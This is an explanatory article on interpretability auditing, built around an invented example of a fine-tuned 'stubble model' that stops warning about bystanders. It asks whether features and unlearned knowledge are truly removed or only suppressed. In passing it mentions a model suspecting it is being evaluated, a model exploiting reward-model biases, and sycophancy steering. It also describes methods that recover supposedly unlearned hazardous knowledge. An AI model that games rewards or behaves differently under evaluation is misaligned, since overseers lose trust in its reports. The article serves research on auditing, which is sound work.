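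Even if the critics are right, neurons have an advantage for an auditor comparing a model with its fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning normally keeps the same neurons and adjusts their connections, so each neuron in last year's stubble model corresponds to the one in the same place in this year's. The list of neurons is complete and doesn't depend on a seed. An MLP's output is also exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions (plus a constant in some models), so no feature can be lost to reconstruction error. If a neuron fired on smoke over roads last year and doesn't fire on the same text this year, the auditor can see the change directly.

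A complete list of neurons isn't a complete list of features. Nanda's worry, as Hindustan Times describes it, is that a neuron with a harmless meaning could do something quite different in combination with another. Regard for bystanders could be such a combination, and it could stop occurring even though every neuron in it keeps its label. The model could also compute part of the feature in its attention modules, which a comparison of MLP neurons doesn't cover.

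Neurons don't solve the problem of rarity either, because researchers label them from the text that activates them. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second use for tornadoes. If fine-tuning removed such a rare use, the neuron's main label would stay the same. The unexplained 2–4% of poles is also a large number, 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with a million neurons and two poles per neuron. Models trained separately, such as Llama and Qwen, don't have matching neurons, so an auditor comparing two such models would need some other way to pair their neurons.

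### What to report with a claim of absence

An auditor who finds no sign of the bystander feature should report how thoroughly they searched. The table shows what that report might include for the stubble models, using invented results.

| What to report | Example | What could still be there |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10 million, from 10,000 documents | A feature active in up to 3 documents in 10,000 |
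| Contexts | 300 varied prompts in which a bystander could get hurt, in the model's chat format | A feature active in up to 1% of such prompts |
| Layers | 8, 13 and 20 of 26, at every token | A feature that is readable only at other layers |
| Seeds | Five crosscoders | A latent that appears in fewer than about 45% of runs |
| Unexplained variance in this year's model | 15% overall, 24% on the 300 prompts | A feature in the part that the crosscoders missed |

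The limits on tokens and contexts assume that the detector fires whenever the feature is active, but absorption can stop it from firing. The 45% figure comes from the chance of missing a latent in all five runs. If a latent appears in 45% of runs, that chance is 0.55⁵, or about 5%.

The unexplained variance is the most worrying result in this example because the crosscoders describe this year's model worst on the prompts where the bystander feature should be active. If they left only 15% of the variance unexplained for last year's model on the same prompts, they could easily have missed a feature that this year's model has. In that case, the auditor should train them on more text of this kind before reporting that any feature is absent.

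## How can one test whether a missing feature is encoded in another form?

Suppose several crosscoders, all trained on plenty of text about fires and roads, find no latent for harm to bystanders in this year's stubble model. The model could still represent that harm in a form they all missed. The table gives five such forms, using activations with two entries. Last year's model produces (1, 0) when a bystander could get hurt and (0, 0) when nobody could.

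| Form in this year's model | A bystander could get hurt | Nobody could get hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Split | (1, 0) for smoke, (0, 1) for a loose dog | (0, 0) |
| Merged | (1, 0), the same as for harm to the farmer | (0, 0) |
| Nonlinear | (1, 1) or (−1, −1) | (1, −1) or (−1, 1) |
| Moved | (0, 0) at the word "smoke", (1, 0) at the end of the question | (0, 0) at both |

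An auditor who reads only the first entry at the word "smoke" would miss the rotated and moved forms, and the dog in the split form. In the merged form, the first entry still responds to danger to bystanders but doesn't distinguish it from danger to the farmer. The model keeps the bystander feature only if its later layers can distinguish the two dangers another way, for example from a feature for who is present.

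The nonlinear form is the hardest to find. The two entries have the same sign when a bystander is in danger and opposite signs otherwise. Neither entry alone indicates whether a bystander is in danger. Both groups of activations average (0, 0), so no single direction separates them.

### Absent for which reader?

A powerful probe trained to search for all five forms at once could detect that drivers are in danger even if the model never computed this. The model computes its activations from the farmer's question, which mentions a road. If enough of the wording can be recovered from the activations, a powerful probe can learn to infer the danger from it. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) makes the general point that if a representation preserves everything about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from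 it.

So a feature can only be absent relative to some class of readers. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, call such a class V and measure how much its best member can learn. If Y is the property and X is what the reader sees, the remaining uncertainty is

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(Y | X),

where f(Y | X) is the probability that reader f gives to the correct answer. The usable information, or V-information, is the drop in uncertainty that comes from seeing X:

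I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If the four activations of the nonlinear form in the table are equally common, danger is as likely as not, so a reader has 1 bit of uncertainty before it receives the activation. The best linear reader still has 1 bit of uncertainty afterwards, so its usable information is 0. A reader that multiplies the two entries gets +1 for danger and −1 for safety, so its usable information is the full 1 bit.

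In standard information theory, processing data can never add information about something else. Processing can, however, increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which is nearly useless to a reader until somebody decrypts it. Similarly, a later layer that multiplied the two entries would create 1 bit of usable information for linear readers.

To test for absence, V should ideally contain everything the model's later layers can compute, because the question is whether those layers could use the feature. *LEACE* (2023), a paper about removing concepts from activations, states that if no reader in V beats a constant guess, the model can't use the concept either, provided that V is expressive enough relative to the model. Nobody knows how to specify exactly the right class. Linear readers are easy to test but may be too weak, while large neural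 networks can compute the feature themselves rather than read it from the activations.

It helps to subtract what a reader could get from the words alone. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes a conditional version of V-information that does this. With x for a simple encoding of the words and h for the activation, it is

I_V(h → Y | x) = H_V(Y | x) − H_V(Y | x, h).

Suppose a linear reader's uncertainty about the feature is 0.6 bits given the words, and 0.2 bits given both the words and the activation. The model's computation has made 0.4 bits usable to that reader. If the activation only lowers the uncertainty to 0.59 bits, the model has added almost nothing for that reader, even if a probe scores well.

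### Could the probe have memorised the answers?

A probe can also succeed by learning that questions containing "smoke" usually involve danger. Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks to measure how easily a probe memorises such links. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. They then calculated

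selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden layer barely improved accuracy on the real task but made the probe much better at memorising.

Comparing two sets of activations by probe accuracy alone can also be misleading. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). An auditor comparing last year's and this year's stubble models should therefore run the control task on both.

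The control probe has to be able to use any shortcut that the real probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in a given activation would succeed. Activations from early in a chain of reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes beat the controls in all 50 cases. For the stubble models, the auditor could shuffle the danger labels among questions about smoke, and separately among questions about dogs, so that the real probe couldn't beat the control from topic alone.

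Low selectivity doesn't show that a feature is absent. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74% on a control task with random labels, which made it look like the least selective probe, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain nothing relevant to random labels. Activations often identify the word, and a probe can use that to look up the word's label.

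### Linear probes on the target model

The easiest test is to train new linear probes on this year's model, at every layer and at several tokens. Unlike Latent Scaling, which checks only the old direction, new probes can find features that have rotated or moved. They can also find split features, because a linear probe can add directions. In the table, the sum of the two entries detects both the smoke and the dog. The auditor should train the probes on some hazards and test them on others, so that the probes can't rely on particular words.

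If a new probe clearly beats both its control and a probe on the words alone, the danger is linearly readable somewhere in this year's model, though later layers may not use it. If every probe fails, the feature could be nonlinear or active only in contexts the auditor didn't include. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) found that linear probes could suggest successful unlearning even when a small decoder, trained to generate text from the same hidden states, still recovered the content.

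### Readers that answer in words

An activation verbaliser is a language model that describes another model's activations in ordinary text. It might reveal an encoding that nobody thought to test for. But it can also add information from its own training that the activations don't contain, which is an extreme form of the problem with powerful probes.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two such methods on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. A model given only the input text, with no activations, did as well as the better method. They then trained a verbaliser on facts about invented people and gave it activations from a model that had never learned those facts. If the verbaliser had relied only on the activations, its answers should have been wrong, but between 12% and 50% were right,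 depending on the method and the question. Some of these may have been guesses from short lists of possible answers, but the verbaliser was evidently also using facts from its own training. A verbaliser made from last year's stubble model could likewise detect smoke and a road in the activations of this year's model and add the danger from its own training.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) adds a check in which one model turns an activation into text and another turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the models when the reconstructed activation closely matches the original. This trains the first model to include the activation's content in the text, and the method may pick up nonlinear features that SAEs and linear probes miss. However, the text still includes made-up claims.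 According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, general topics were correct about 64% of the time and specific details 24%.

A verbaliser's failure to mention a feature is also weak evidence that the feature is absent. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being evaluated, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' verbaliser detected this suspicion less often than the model wrote it. They had sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, but the verbaliser found no sign of the suspicion even at the tokens next to where the model wrote it. In another experiment, a verbaliser trained near the middle of a model revealed that the model was exploiting known biases in its training rewards, but one trained at a later layer did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that some information in activations may be impossible to put into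 words.

### Translating between the models

Model stitching uses the reference model to guide the search. The auditor runs both models on the same text and fits a matrix T and an offset c that predict the target's activations from the reference's, by minimising

Σᵢ ‖T hᵣ,ᵢ + c − hₜ,ᵢ‖².

An auditor can take the direction r for harm to bystanders in last year's model, translate it into this year's model with the best linear map T, and steer this year's model with the result, Tr. Jiralerspong and Bricken's exclusivity score works this way.

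In the earlier three-entry example, T can separate rotation from loss. It maps last year's smoke direction, (0, 0, 2), to this year's, (0, 2, 0), which has the same length. It maps the bystander direction, (0, 3, 0), to (0, 0.1, 0), which is a thirtieth as long. But if the auditor stretches this second result back to its old length before steering, it becomes (0, 3, 0), which points in the smoke direction in this year's model. The model might then write about smoke, and perhaps even mention drivers, although T preserved almost none of the bystander feature. The auditor should therefore report the length of Tr as well as the effect of steering with it.

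Translation can work even between quite different models. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that made Llama sycophantic and translated it into Qwen by a related method, using the shared latents of their crosscoder. They found the latents closest to the direction in Llama and averaged those latents' decoder vectors in Qwen. The averaged vector made Qwen flatter its users in a very similar way, even though no single latent closely matched the original direction. This suggests that Qwen's later layers can use a counterpart of the direction.

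Failure is harder to interpret, because the matrix T minimises the error over all the text, so a rare feature hardly affects it, and because T can't express a feature that became nonlinear. The auditor can make the feature less rare by fitting T on text about bystanders. It also helps to reverse the prediction by measuring how well a linear map from this year's activations predicts the strength of last year's bystander latent. This is a probe that gets its labels from the reference model, and its variance explained measures usable information, as Xu and colleagues show for linear regression. As with other probes, the auditor has to subtract what the words alone would predict.

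### Erasing the concept

Probes and translations test whether information is present, but they don't show whether the model uses it. Concept erasure removes the information from the activations and lets the model continue running. If this year's model then stops recommending still mornings for fires near roads, it was probably using some form of the feature.

Many researchers remove only the direction that a probe found, which often leaves the information in place. In an example from Jiang (2026), *Refit the Probe*, a model stores a property y twice, as h = (y, y). If the probe reads the first entry, removing its direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y perfectly from the second entry. In Jiang's experiments on small sequence models, new probes trained after the removal recovered the original probes' accuracy in every case checked, including one where accuracy was 98.7% before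 the removal and 98.8% after.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear probe, removes its direction, and repeats until a new probe does no better than guessing. When Jiang removed all these directions from two pretrained models, their relative accuracy fell by 71% and 89%. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%. Removing a single direction did the most damage several layers before the layer where the property was easiest to read, so testing only the layer where probes work best could miss where the model relies on the feature.

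Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test which properties BERT, an older language model, relies on to predict words. The table shows BERT's accuracy when it could see the word it had to predict.

| Property | Before | After erasing the property | After erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Start of a phrase | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
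| Grammatical dependencies | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A linear probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. But erasing that information didn't make BERT worse at predicting words it could see, and it lowered accuracy by less than one point when the word was hidden. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries at an earlier layer. Erasing dependency information lowered accuracy much more, but the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did nearly as much damage. When the researchers gave the erased property back as a label and retrained the final step, accuracy recovered for most properties but reached only 74% for dependencies, so that erasure must have removed other information as well.

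LEACE achieves linear erasure in a single step, with the smallest possible change to the activations on average. Its formula is

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ).

Here μ is the average activation, and W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. P keeps only the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. In Jiang's example, both copies of y correlate with the concept, so LEACE removes both by replacing every activation with the average.

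LEACE's guarantee rests on the theorem that no linear probe can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if the average activation is the same with and without the concept. The averages can match even when the activations still contain the information. They already match in the nonlinear form described at the start, so LEACE would leave it unchanged.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, show that information can also stay linearly readable within subgroups. Suppose there are ten questions about fires, eight of them dangerous to bystanders, and ten about dogs, two of them dangerous. After erasure, one entry is −2 for the dangerous fires, −5 for the harmless fires, 3 for the dangerous dogs and 0 for the harmless dogs. Its average is −1 for both the dangerous and the harmless questions, so a linear reader fitted to this entry on all 20 questions does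 no better than guessing. But among the fires alone, or the dogs alone, the entry perfectly separates dangerous questions from harmless ones. He and colleagues found information left within subgroups in all four vision models they tested on photographs of faces. They also note that the eraser's guarantee holds only for the data used to fit it.

Stronger erasure is possible, but *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls the nonlinear problem largely open. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) could still partly recover protected attributes, such as gender, after applying earlier nonlinear methods. Their method protects better against nonlinear readers, but stronger protection tends to remove more useful information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) also calls the guarantees of earlier nonlinear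 methods limited. *LEACE* defends linear erasure by arguing that networks seem to encode features in linear subspaces. That may be true of most features, but an auditor looking for re-encoding can't assume it.

Even after a concept is completely erased at one layer, later layers can recompute it from whatever remains. *LEACE* therefore includes concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer in turn. If scrubbing changes this year's advice no more than a random control does, the model probably isn't using a linear form of the bystander feature on those questions. It could still have the feature and use it elsewhere.

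### Steering and patching

Steering can show that later layers respond to a direction, but the researcher supplies that direction, so the model could lack the feature even if steering brings the warnings back.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. If the auditor copies last year's activations into this year's model, they may carry the information with them, so the test would not show whether this year's model encodes it. The auditor learns more by using this year's model for both runs. The auditor asks about a field beside a busy road and about the same field beside a closed road, then copies activations from the second run into the first, one layer and token at a time. If the advice changes to match the closed road, this year's model computed a difference between the two situations, and its later layers used it. Because the auditor copies whole activations,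 the test works for nonlinear features too.

Copying only part of an activation can give a misleading result. Jiang mentions work by Makelov and colleagues in which a patch changed the output through a pathway that is normally dormant. Suppose the first entry of an activation tracks danger but has no effect on later layers, while the second is always zero but would trigger a warning if it were nonzero. The activation is (0, 0) for a safe question and (1, 0) for a dangerous one. If the auditor patches the diagonal direction from the dangerous run into the safe one, the activation becomes (0.5, 0.5) and a warning appears. Copying the whole activation gives (1, 0), and no warning appears. A result from patching one direction therefore needs checking against a patch of the whole activation.

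A patch may fail because it was applied in the wrong place. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". They edited the description of the activation to be about a mouse, then turned the edited description back into an activation. Steering with the difference changed the rhyme about half the time, but replacing the whole activation had no effect. The same replacement did work on Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. They suggest that the plan in Opus 4.6 may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens. An auditor may therefore have to patch several tokens or layers together before drawing conclusions from a failed patch.

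### How quickly does the concept return?

Every test so far reads or changes activations, but a model could also retain traces of a feature in its weights without computing it on any of the test questions. Brief retraining can reveal these traces. The auditor trains this year's model on a few examples of warnings, counts the steps until it warns reliably, and repeats the training on a similar model that never had the feature. If this year's model learns much faster, its weights probably retained something useful, and the feature counts as suppressed. Reisizadeh and colleagues saw supposedly forgotten material return after 75 steps of training on a small part of it.

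The comparison matters because training on the new examples can itself teach the model the missing feature. A model that already represents roads, people and injuries might quickly build a bystander feature even if it never had one. The comparison model should therefore be similar in size, skill and knowledge of everything other than bystanders. The auditor should also train on examples about smoke and test on examples about dogs and drones. The test should include harmless questions to detect a model that has merely learned to add a warning to every answer.

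Slow relearning suggests that the feature is absent, but fine-tuning may also have made the model harder to train in general. The auditor can check this by teaching both models an unrelated habit and comparing how quickly they learn it. Even very fast relearning doesn't show whether the model was using the feature before retraining.

### One case through all the tests

The results below are invented. An auditor has many pairs of questions about hazards near a road. The two questions in each pair differ only in whether the road is busy or closed. The auditor trains the probes on questions about fires and tests them on questions about dogs and drones. In the first four tests, the auditor reads or changes activations at the word for the hazard in layer 13 of 26, where last year's model represented the danger.

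| Test | Last year's model | This year's model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's probe | 95% correct | 51% correct | 50% by chance |
| New linear probe | 95% correct | 66% correct | 64% from the words alone |
| Steering with the bystander direction, translated for this year's model | 85% of answers warn | 4% of answers warn | 3% in this year's model without steering |
| Erasing the danger, for fires near busy roads | Advice to wait for still weather falls from 80% to 30% | Stays at 40% | 40% in this year's model after erasing random directions |
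| Patching from closed road to busy road, at every layer and token | Largest effect at layer 13, at the hazard word | At layer 20, at the end of the question, advice to wait for still weather falls from 40% to 15% | 39% after patching from another busy road |
| Retraining until the model warns about new hazards | Not needed | 50 steps | 400 steps for a model that never had the feature |

The auditor looked in the same place in all four tests, so their agreement adds little evidence that the feature is gone. The patching result shows that this year's model does distinguish a busy road from a closed one, and that the difference affects its advice.

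The patch might have copied a decision to recommend still weather instead of the danger behind it. To check, the auditor trains another linear probe at layer 20, at the end of the question. The probe scores 88% on dogs and drones, compared with 64% using the words alone. Since still weather is irrelevant to a loose dog, the probe is probably detecting something more general than that decision.

The remaining explanation is that this year's model now encodes the feature at a later layer and token. It still uses the feature in some of its advice, but no longer mentions the danger. The retraining result is consistent with this, but on its own it would be equally consistent with a suppressed feature.

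If patching had found nothing, even with several layers and tokens patched together, and retraining had taken about 400 steps, the best explanation would have been that the feature was absent. But every test in the table could still have missed a feature that this year's model uses only in news reports.

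## Does unlearning remove a feature or only hide it?

To know how far to trust the tests for a missing feature, researchers need to try them on a model that certainly lacks one. Unlearned models seem ideal for this because researchers choose what knowledge to remove and can keep the original as the reference model. A crosscoder can compare the two as easily as it compares any model with its fine-tuned version.

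But developers mostly judge unlearning by what the model writes, and a model that stops giving an answer may still compute it. If it does, a researcher who has labelled the feature "absent" will count a correct detection as an error. Suppose ten unlearned stubble models have all stopped mentioning bystanders, but eight of them still represent the danger. With all ten labelled "absent", a perfect test would be marked wrong on those eight, while a test that uses only the answers would be marked right on all ten.

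### What would count as removal

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the weights of the trained model and U the unlearning procedure. Unlearning has removed the fact if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about the other. In other words, if the correct answer had been 1949, the weights after unlearning would have looked no different, apart from random variation. The definition works only for facts that nobody could guess from other knowledge.

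*Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse the word "unlearning". It sets another standard, under which the unlearned model should resemble one trained on everything except the forgotten data. Many so-called unlearning methods are instead designed to make certain outputs less likely, train the model to refuse, or overwrite one answer with another.

Matching a model that never saw the removed data can take more than deleting features. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) shows that retraining without even a tiny part of the data can produce features that the original model never had. Suppose the word "smoke" nearly always meant danger to drivers in last year's training text. A model trained without that text might have had to learn about wind direction instead. An unlearned model could lose the old feature without gaining the new one. The researcher could still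 use it as an example of a model that lacks the old feature, but shouldn't treat it as a copy of a model that never saw the text.

### How the main methods work

Gradient-based methods reverse ordinary training. Gradient ascent raises the model's loss on the text to be forgotten, but this quickly damages the model's other abilities. Gradient difference therefore also trains on text worth keeping, by minimising −L_forget + αL_retain, where the two terms are the losses on each set of text and α sets the balance. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) limits how strongly training can change the model by comparing it with the original.

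Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes a chosen layer's activations on the text to be forgotten towards a random direction, while holding its activations on other text in place.

SAE-based methods look for latents that respond mainly to the forgotten text. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, subtract the contributions of such latents while the model is running:

h′ = h − α Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ.

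The weights don't change, so the model still computes the feature in every layer before the subtraction. Zehavi and colleagues don't claim to delete anything from the weights. They also found that ordinary SAEs separate narrow targets badly, probably because these targets affect the reconstruction error so little. In one layer of a Qwen model, the three strongest directions in background text had about 329 times as much energy (squared size) as the three strongest directions left in the text to be forgotten after removing the background ones.

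*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) trains the model's weights until the chosen SAE latents stay inactive. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on questions about hazardous biology fell from 68.3% to 30.9%, close to guessing, while accuracy on ordinary biology fell only from 76.8% to 74.1%. An auditor who then checked the model with the same SAE would learn little, because the training was designed to keep those latents inactive. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that information may survive in a more distributed form.

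A new dictionary doesn't settle the question either. In *Reviving Your MNEME*, the crosscoders' decoder vectors got shorter as forgetting increased, but this could happen whether training had weakened, moved or deleted the features.

*Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (2022) proposed EU-k, a layer-reset method that freezes the early layers and retrains the last k from scratch on the remaining data. A gentler version, CF-k, continues training the last k layers without resetting them.

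### Putting the old features back

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to tell whether unlearning removes a feature from an image classifier or only hides it. They took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a large set of labelled images, and fine-tuned it on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. They then used 12 methods to make it forget the class "bird".

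At each of three layers, they used an SAE to pick the 20 latents that best identified birds. Switching these off in the original model cut its accuracy on birds by 95 to 99 percentage points and barely affected the other classes, so the original model clearly depended on them. Next, they ran each unlearned model on pictures of birds and changed the strength of each of these latents to

u + 10(o − u),

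where u is its strength in the unlearned model and o its strength in the original. If the model then answered "bird", they counted the feature as suppressed. The table shows accuracy on birds for six of the methods.

| Method | Before restoration | Restored at layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without birds, from the ImageNet-21K model | 0% | 95.7% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
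| Training on random labels | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SalUn (changes the weights most relevant to birds) | 0% | 63.3% | 72.8% | 96.3% |
| Bad-T (imitates an incompetent teacher) | 9.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0% |
| CF-k | 12.2% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 27.2% |
| EU-k | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress the class, while EU-k deletes it. They found a similar pattern with gas pumps in ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, though for some methods the restored accuracy was high only in the deeper layers.

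Their design doesn't support either conclusion very well. Like any patch from another model, the formula can itself supply the missing information. If a latent has strength 2 in the original model and 0 in the unlearned one, the later layers receive a strength of 20. A model whose early layers had lost all information about birds would get the same result if its later layers were intact.

Jang and colleagues attribute the retrained model's restored accuracy to features left over from ImageNet-21K, and the model very probably does still represent birds. But it saw only the other nine classes during retraining, so it had no examples from which to learn that those features should lead to the answer "bird". The tenfold signal may instead have lowered the scores of those nine classes until "bird" had the highest score. Inserting equally strong values into unrelated latents would test this, but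 they report no such control.

EU-k could mislead in the opposite direction. At a frozen layer, u and o are equal, so the formula changes nothing. For example, a latent of strength 2 becomes 2 + 10(2 − 2) = 2. Accuracy then has to stay at 0%, even though the frozen layers compute the bird features exactly as before. Jang and colleagues don't state k. If the layers they tested were among the reset ones, the 0% could just mean that the new layers can't use the old latents. In both cases, the layers below the reset ones still work as before, so EU-k deletes a feature only if the reset covers all the layers that compute it.

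### Information that doesn't reach the output

In language models, Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that activations can contain a secret that the output hardly reveals. Let S be the secret, R the activation just before the model's final step, Z the next token and C the text so far. Along some direction v, each possible secret shifts R by an average amount μ, and random noise with variance τ² blurs the shift. Assuming that the noise is normally distributed and independent of the secret and the text,

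I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ).

The entropy power N(μ) measures how widely μ is spread, and for a normal distribution it equals the variance. The number ε measures how unevenly a step along v changes the scores of different tokens. If the step adds 3 to every score, ε is zero, because the model's probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

For example, if μ is normally distributed with variance 9, τ² is 1 and ε is 0.1, the activation contains at least 1.7 bits of information about the secret, while the output contains at most 0.13 bits. Unlearning can therefore remove all information about the secret from the output by changing only the final step.

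The theorem shows that such hiding is possible, but not that unlearning usually causes it. Its lower bound is also uninformative for a yes-or-no property such as danger to bystanders. If μ can take only a few separate values, its entropy power is zero, which makes the bound zero. But the scores can still cancel in the same way, so the output could hide a yes-or-no property too.

Reisizadeh and colleagues looked for hidden information in real models by training a small decoder at each layer on 80% of the forgotten questions and testing it on the rest. One question asked when a stag party took place, and the answer was 2005. After unlearning with NPO, the model answered 2004, but the decoder at a late layer produced 2005. On hazardous biology, RMU scored better than NPO in multiple-choice tests, but the decoders recovered more of the forgotten information from the RMU model.

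Some of this may be overstated. One of the benchmarks, TOFU, has 20 questions about each of its invented authors. A random split would put questions about the same author in both the training and test sets, so the decoder may have picked up some answers from related ones. The paper also doesn't test a decoder on a model that never learned the material, which would have shown how well a decoder can do when the knowledge is absent.

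Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose a remedy, PARS, which trains the model to make such decoders fail. It helped, but didn't remove everything. On a set of news articles, NPO cut the score for word-for-word recall from 56.3 to 0.3, and brief retraining on a few of the articles brought it back to 41.5. With PARS, the score fell to 0.9 and returned to 26.8. On TOFU, the two methods had identical scores of 20.4 after retraining. (The text credits PARS with a 61% improvement in word-for-word recall over another method, SAM, but the scores in its table, 26.8 and 41.3, give 35%.)

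### Recovering facts without supplying them

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) found a way to recover forgotten facts without training the model on them again. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B on facts about 200 invented authors, then trained the models to prefer "I don't know" to the right answers about two of them. When both stages were in English, Qwen's score on English questions about those two authors fell from 93 to about 3.

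They then made another copy of the fine-tuned model, had it unlearn different authors, and measured how this shifted the activations at each layer. Subtracting that shift from the first unlearned model's activations recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. Random vectors of the same size recovered much less.

This is better evidence of suppression than Jang and colleagues' restoration. The shift came from questions about other authors, so it could hardly have contained details about the two forgotten ones. Those details must still have been in the unlearned model. However, Xiang and colleagues tuned the strength and location of the steering on the forgotten facts to estimate the worst case, so the recovery rates are upper bounds for this kind of steering.

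A shift measured only on English questions also recovered facts in Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. This fits with the finding that unlearning changed the similarity between the activations for a question and for its translation mainly in the late layers, and barely in the early and middle ones. One model that had learned the facts in Turkish scored only 11 when questioned in English, yet unlearning them in English lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the languages share an internal representation of the facts and that unlearning mostly blocks the later step of putting them into words.

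Deeb and Roger had used retraining for the same purpose two years earlier. They chose facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unconnected events, and had Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. Since the retraining couldn't teach the test facts, any that came back must have survived in the weights. They measured

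recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with each of three methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. A model that guesses among four answers gets 25% right, so even pure guessing gives a recovery rate above zero. If the original model scored 70%, for instance, guessing would give a recovery rate of 36%, which is still far below 88%.

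To check that the test could detect hidden facts, they built a model known to contain some. They taught it random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and trained the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays. Accuracy on these fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays quickly raised it to 83%. They warn that the test could fail if unlearning hid each fact in a different place, because uncovering one fact wouldn't uncover the others.

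### When two good tests disagree

*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) adds a comparison that most of this work lacks. Kaleem taught two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the birthplaces of invented people, and trained other copies without 48 of those people. In another set of models, Kaleem froze the lower layers and unlearned the 48 people in the upper layers, so the lower layers still had the facts.

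Kaleem then scored how well each test could tell these models apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The models' answers barely separated hidden facts from facts a model had never learned, scoring 0.51 to 0.58. Linear probes scored 0.81 to 0.91. Retraining a model on half the people and measuring the gain on the other half scored 0.65 to 0.80.

The tests passed this check but gave conflicting results on real unlearning methods. On the Qwen model, probes scored only 0.50 to 0.62 when comparing NPO or RMU with the never-taught model, which suggests that the facts were gone. But the RMU model relearned much faster than the never-taught one, scoring 0.82. NPO's relearning score was only 0.58 to 0.61, which is weak evidence with only 48 people, though it was slightly higher on GPT-2. NPO also met the limit on damage to the Qwen model's general ability in only one of three runs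 until Kaleem relaxed the limit.

A simpler measurement, the probability a model gives to a person's correct birth city, differed between every unlearned model and the model that was never taught the facts. After RMU, Qwen gave the right city a probability about 2,400 times lower than the never-taught model did, and after NPO the probability was lower still. Missing knowledge doesn't explain this gap, because the never-taught model lacks the same knowledge. General damage explains almost none of RMU's drop, because the RMU model's probabilities for people that no model had learned about hardly changed.

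A model that gives the right city an unusually low probability hasn't removed the fact by Deeb and Roger's definition, because the low probability is a clue to the answer. The model may no longer use the fact in any normal way, but its weights still depend on the answer. Similarly, a stubble model that had learned not to mention drivers might mention them less often than a model that was never taught to consider them. An auditor with a suitable never-taught model for comparison could check for this without access to the activations.

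### Cases where the knowledge didn't come back

The best evidence of real deletion comes from Deeb and Roger's main experiment with random birthdays, which the model had learned in fine-tuning. After unlearning by gradient difference or by training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, so accuracy after retraining must also have been below 35%. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining. The two methods had therefore left little or nothing that retraining could recover. RMU's recovery rate was still high.

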